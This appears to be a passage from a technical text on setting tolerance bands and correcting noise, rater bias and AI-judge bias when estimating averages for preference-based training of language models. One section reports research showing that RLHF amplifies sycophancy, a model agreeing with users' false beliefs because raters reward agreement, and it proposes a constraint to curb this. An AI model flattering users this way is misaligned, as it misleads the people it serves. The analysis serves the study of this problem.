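Dudík, Phillips and Schapire derived such a rule in *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation* (2004), and more fully in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (2007). They applied it to mapping where a species lives from its recorded sightings, which often number a hundred or fewer.

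For k features that each lie between 0 and 1, and n independent observations, they set

b = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every true average then lies inside its band. In that case the rest of the argument takes one line. Define the loss of a multiplier as ln Z(λ) − λ·μ. Replacing μ with μ̂ changes the loss by at most b|λ|, where |λ| is the sum of the multipliers' absolute values. If λ̂ is the band's solution and λ* is any other choice, then

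true loss of λ̂ ≤ measured loss of λ̂ + b|λ̂| ≤ measured loss of λ* + b|λ*| ≤ true loss of λ* + 2b|λ*|

The middle step holds because λ̂ minimises the measured loss plus the penalty. Let q be the distribution the observations came from. Differences in true loss equal differences in KL divergence from q, so the fitted tilt is at most 2b|λ*| nats further from q than the best tilt is.

With one feature, 100 observations and δ = 5%, the band width b is 0.14. Increasing the number of features to 100 raises b only to 0.20, because k appears inside a logarithm. With one feature and 10,000 observations, b is 0.014. The band width should shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The quadratic penalty has a similar guarantee, with s also shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, but that guarantee assumes a known limit on the size of λ and can get worse in proportion to √k when many features are irrelevant.

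The rule is conservative. On the four replies' scale of 0 to 3, it gives a band of ±0.41 for 100 ratings, twice the width of the two-standard-error band, and the solution's mean would be just 1.09. In their own experiments, Dudík and colleagues used b₀·σ̂/√n instead, where σ̂ is the feature's standard deviation in the sample and b₀ is one tuning constant for all features. *On Tsallis Entropy Bias and Generalized Maximum Entropy Models* (2010) calls such settings ad hoc, since they overfit the sample when tight and waste its information when loose.

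The guarantee covers only estimation, not whether q is good behaviour. It also assumes independent observations, and 1,000 ratings from 20 enthusiastic users contain much less information than 1,000 from 1,000 users.

### When the source of the noise is known

Sometimes the developer knows how the measurement distorts the truth. Suppose 90% of users approve of a model's replies, but one answer in ten gets reversed at random. The recorded approval rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Random reversals pull every rate towards 50%, so collecting more answers doesn't help and a band centred on 82% is in the wrong place. With a known reversal rate ε, the correction is

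μ = (recorded rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

which gives 0.72/0.8 = 90%. The price is a standard error 1.25 times as large. At ε = 0.5 the answers contain no information.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar correction for DPO. The correction multiplies the ordinary loss by 1 − ε, subtracts ε times the loss with the labels reversed, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. According to the guide, most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%.

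Bogert and Kothe generalise this situation in their principle of uncertain maximum entropy. An analyst wants the distribution of some outcome but sees only a noisy signal of it. In an example from *Notes on Generalizing the Maximum Entropy Principle to Uncertain Data* (2021), a listener has to infer words from unclear phonemes. The analyst knows how likely each signal is given each outcome. The principle selects the highest-entropy distribution among those that produce the observed signal frequencies and are exponential tilts with the chosen features.

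One of their small examples can be restated in terms of replies. Suppose an automatic checker flags 5% of A replies, 45% of B replies and 5% of C replies, and flags 10% of all replies. B must then make up 12.5% of replies. Ordinary maximum entropy would split the rest equally between A and C, giving each 43.75%. But if the only feature is whether a reply is A, a tilt of the uniform distribution must give B and C the same probability, so C also gets 12.5% and A gets 75%.

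The checker can't distinguish A from C, so the 75% figure comes entirely from the assumption about features. The method recovers the truth if that assumption is right, but its answer could be far off if not. A developer can seldom be sure that people's ideal answers follow a tilt on two or three chosen features.

Bogert and Kothe tested the principle on random problems with ten outcomes, built so that the assumption held. With unlimited data, about 57% of runs recovered the true distribution almost exactly. Errors were smaller with fewer features and more kinds of signal, and adding a second noisy signal greatly reduced them.

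For finite samples, the method replaces the exact signal frequencies with a region around them. If the uniform distribution falls inside this region, the method returns it. With fewer than about 12 samples, the results were close to uniform. At moderate sample sizes, the method did no better than a simpler one that first estimates the outcomes by maximum entropy and then fits the features. It did better only with large samples. A smaller region gave lower average error but more often left no solution. The principle seems most useful for large datasets with well-understood noise, such as the deliberately random answers in Apple's privacy system.

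### Averaging over possible multipliers

A Bayesian analyst would keep a probability distribution over λ rather than choose one value. In *Maximum entropy method: sampling bias*, Fernandez-de-Cossio and Fernandez-de-Cossio Diaz (2015) argue that it is a mistake to treat a sample average as the true expectation, because the result describes a random draw from the sample already collected. They propose averaging the tilts, weighting each by the probability of its λ given the data. For a coin, this gives Laplace's rule of succession, so after a single toss that lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is two-thirds rather than 1.

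The effect of averaging depends heavily on the prior. The coin result assumes that every value of the coin's true average is equally likely beforehand, but the general formula assumes that every λ is equally likely. Under that second prior, the averaged distribution has the same mean as the sample (as long as the sample mean isn't at an extreme), so averaging spreads the distribution out without correcting its mean.

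The penalties in the dual also correspond to priors on λ. A quadratic penalty gives the most probable λ under a normal prior centred on zero, and an absolute-value penalty does the same for a prior sharply peaked at zero. In the four-reply example, if the 10 ratings averaging 1.5 are treated as the scores of replies drawn from the unknown tilt, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives λ = 0.42 and a mean of 1.46, compared with 1.00 from the two-standard-error band. Reducing the prior's standard deviation to 0.2 gives a mean of 1.15. For a policy that will improve with further feedback, moving part of the way towards the measured average seems more sensible than waiting for the reference average to leave the band, but the developer has to justify the prior. With 10,000 ratings, the choice hardly matters.

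### Biased raters

More ratings don't reduce a bias that the raters share. If raters overrate the replies by 0.3 points, a band of two standard errors around the average of 20 ratings will probably contain the true average, but with 10,000 ratings the band is so narrow that it almost certainly won't. The developer would need to know the size of the bias to widen the band enough to cover it, and could then subtract the bias instead.

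Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what such a bias does to a policy. For any behaviour g, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, the tilt changes its average by

E_p[g] − E_π0[g] = Cov_π0(g, exp(λφ)) / Z(λ)

For a small λ, this is about λ times the covariance of g and φ under the reference model. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief half the time, and raters' taste for agreement adds 0.5 points to the score of every agreeing reply but changes nothing else. The tilt then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5λ), so the model agrees 62% of the time at λ = 1 and 73% at λ = 2. If the reference model almost never agrees with false beliefs, the same tilt raises its agreement rate by far fewer percentage points. If agreeing replies score lower on average, a small λ makes agreement less common, but a high λ can make it more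 common when a few agreeing replies have very high scores.

Score gaps in favour of agreement were common in their experiments, and gaps changed the model's behaviour in every setup they considered. They propose choosing, from the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, the one closest to the ordinarily trained policy. The solution subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies, so the method is a one-sided moment constraint with the trained policy as the reference. It requires a new measurement, because someone has to identify false beliefs and the replies that agree with them.

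Bias can also come from who responds, because users who click thumbs-up may differ from those who don't. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts comparisons with population evidence only where the sampling method supports them. In *Maximum Entropy Distribution Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, Dudík and Schapire show how a developer who has information about selection bias can build that information into the penalty.

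Recent methods for noisy preference data mostly work on individual comparisons. *PORT* (2026) sorts them into those that soften the labels, those that filter out suspicious pairs and those that give such pairs less weight. Wu, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, come closer to a tolerance band. They train against the worst rankings within a set distance of the observed ones, and the worst case is the reverse of the model's current order. This improved robustness to noise, with little loss of performance when the labels were clean.

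Random noise does limited damage when there is enough data. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiments with noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and quality grew in the same pattern as before, though the fit was slightly looser. The effect of systematic noise can sometimes be reduced too. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested label reversals that depended on response length and made shorter answers look better. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose labels look fragile, and it beat earlier noise-resistant methods under both random and length-based reversals. This weighting is impossible with only a single average, because suspicious ratings can no longer be identified.

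### Averages from automatic judges and other models

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, but these judges have biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that adding a few human labels to a large set of automatic ones does not generally remove the bias. Suppose a judge approves of 80% of 10,000 replies, and people approve of 72% of another 400. Pooling the two sets gives an approval rate of 79.7%.

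Their correction uses the human labels to measure the judge's error. If the judge approves of 79% of the 400 replies that people rated, its approval rate is 7 points too high, and the corrected figure for the 10,000 is 73%. Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to DPO's training loss. On sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, the results were close to those from training on human labels alone. The human sample still limits the precision. If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of replies, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 for the 400 human ratings alone.

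The subtraction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both sets of replies, which may not be true if different models wrote them. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each rated response by the ratio of its probability under the model of interest to its probability under the model that wrote it. The same problem arises whenever a developer uses an approval rate measured on last year's model to evaluate a new one.

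Reweighting works only when the policy is close to the model whose outputs people rated. If a policy π is KL(π ‖ q) nats from the rated model q, n ratings of q's outputs are worth at most about n·e^(−KL) ratings of π's own outputs. In the four-reply example, 100 ratings of the reference model's replies are worth about 23 ratings of replies from the policy with a mean of 2.5. At a divergence of 10 nats, it takes at least 22,000 ratings of q's outputs to match one rating of π's. Over-optimisation makes this worse, because training can amplify a preference model's errors rather than average over them, as *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out.

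### Repeated use of the same ratings

Reusing one sample creates a bias even if every rating is honest. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model and estimates each one's average with a standard error of 0.1. The best-looking version will appear about 0.19 points better than it is. If its measured average becomes the next target, the next version will be trained toward an inflated value.

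The guarantee for tolerance bands also assumes that the developer chose the features before looking at the data. A developer who tries 100 features and keeps the five with the most striking averages should calculate the band width for 100. That correction is easy, but it requires an accurate count of everything the developer tried. When later choices depend on earlier results in ways that nobody recorded, it is safer to collect fresh ratings of the final policy and keep them out of training.
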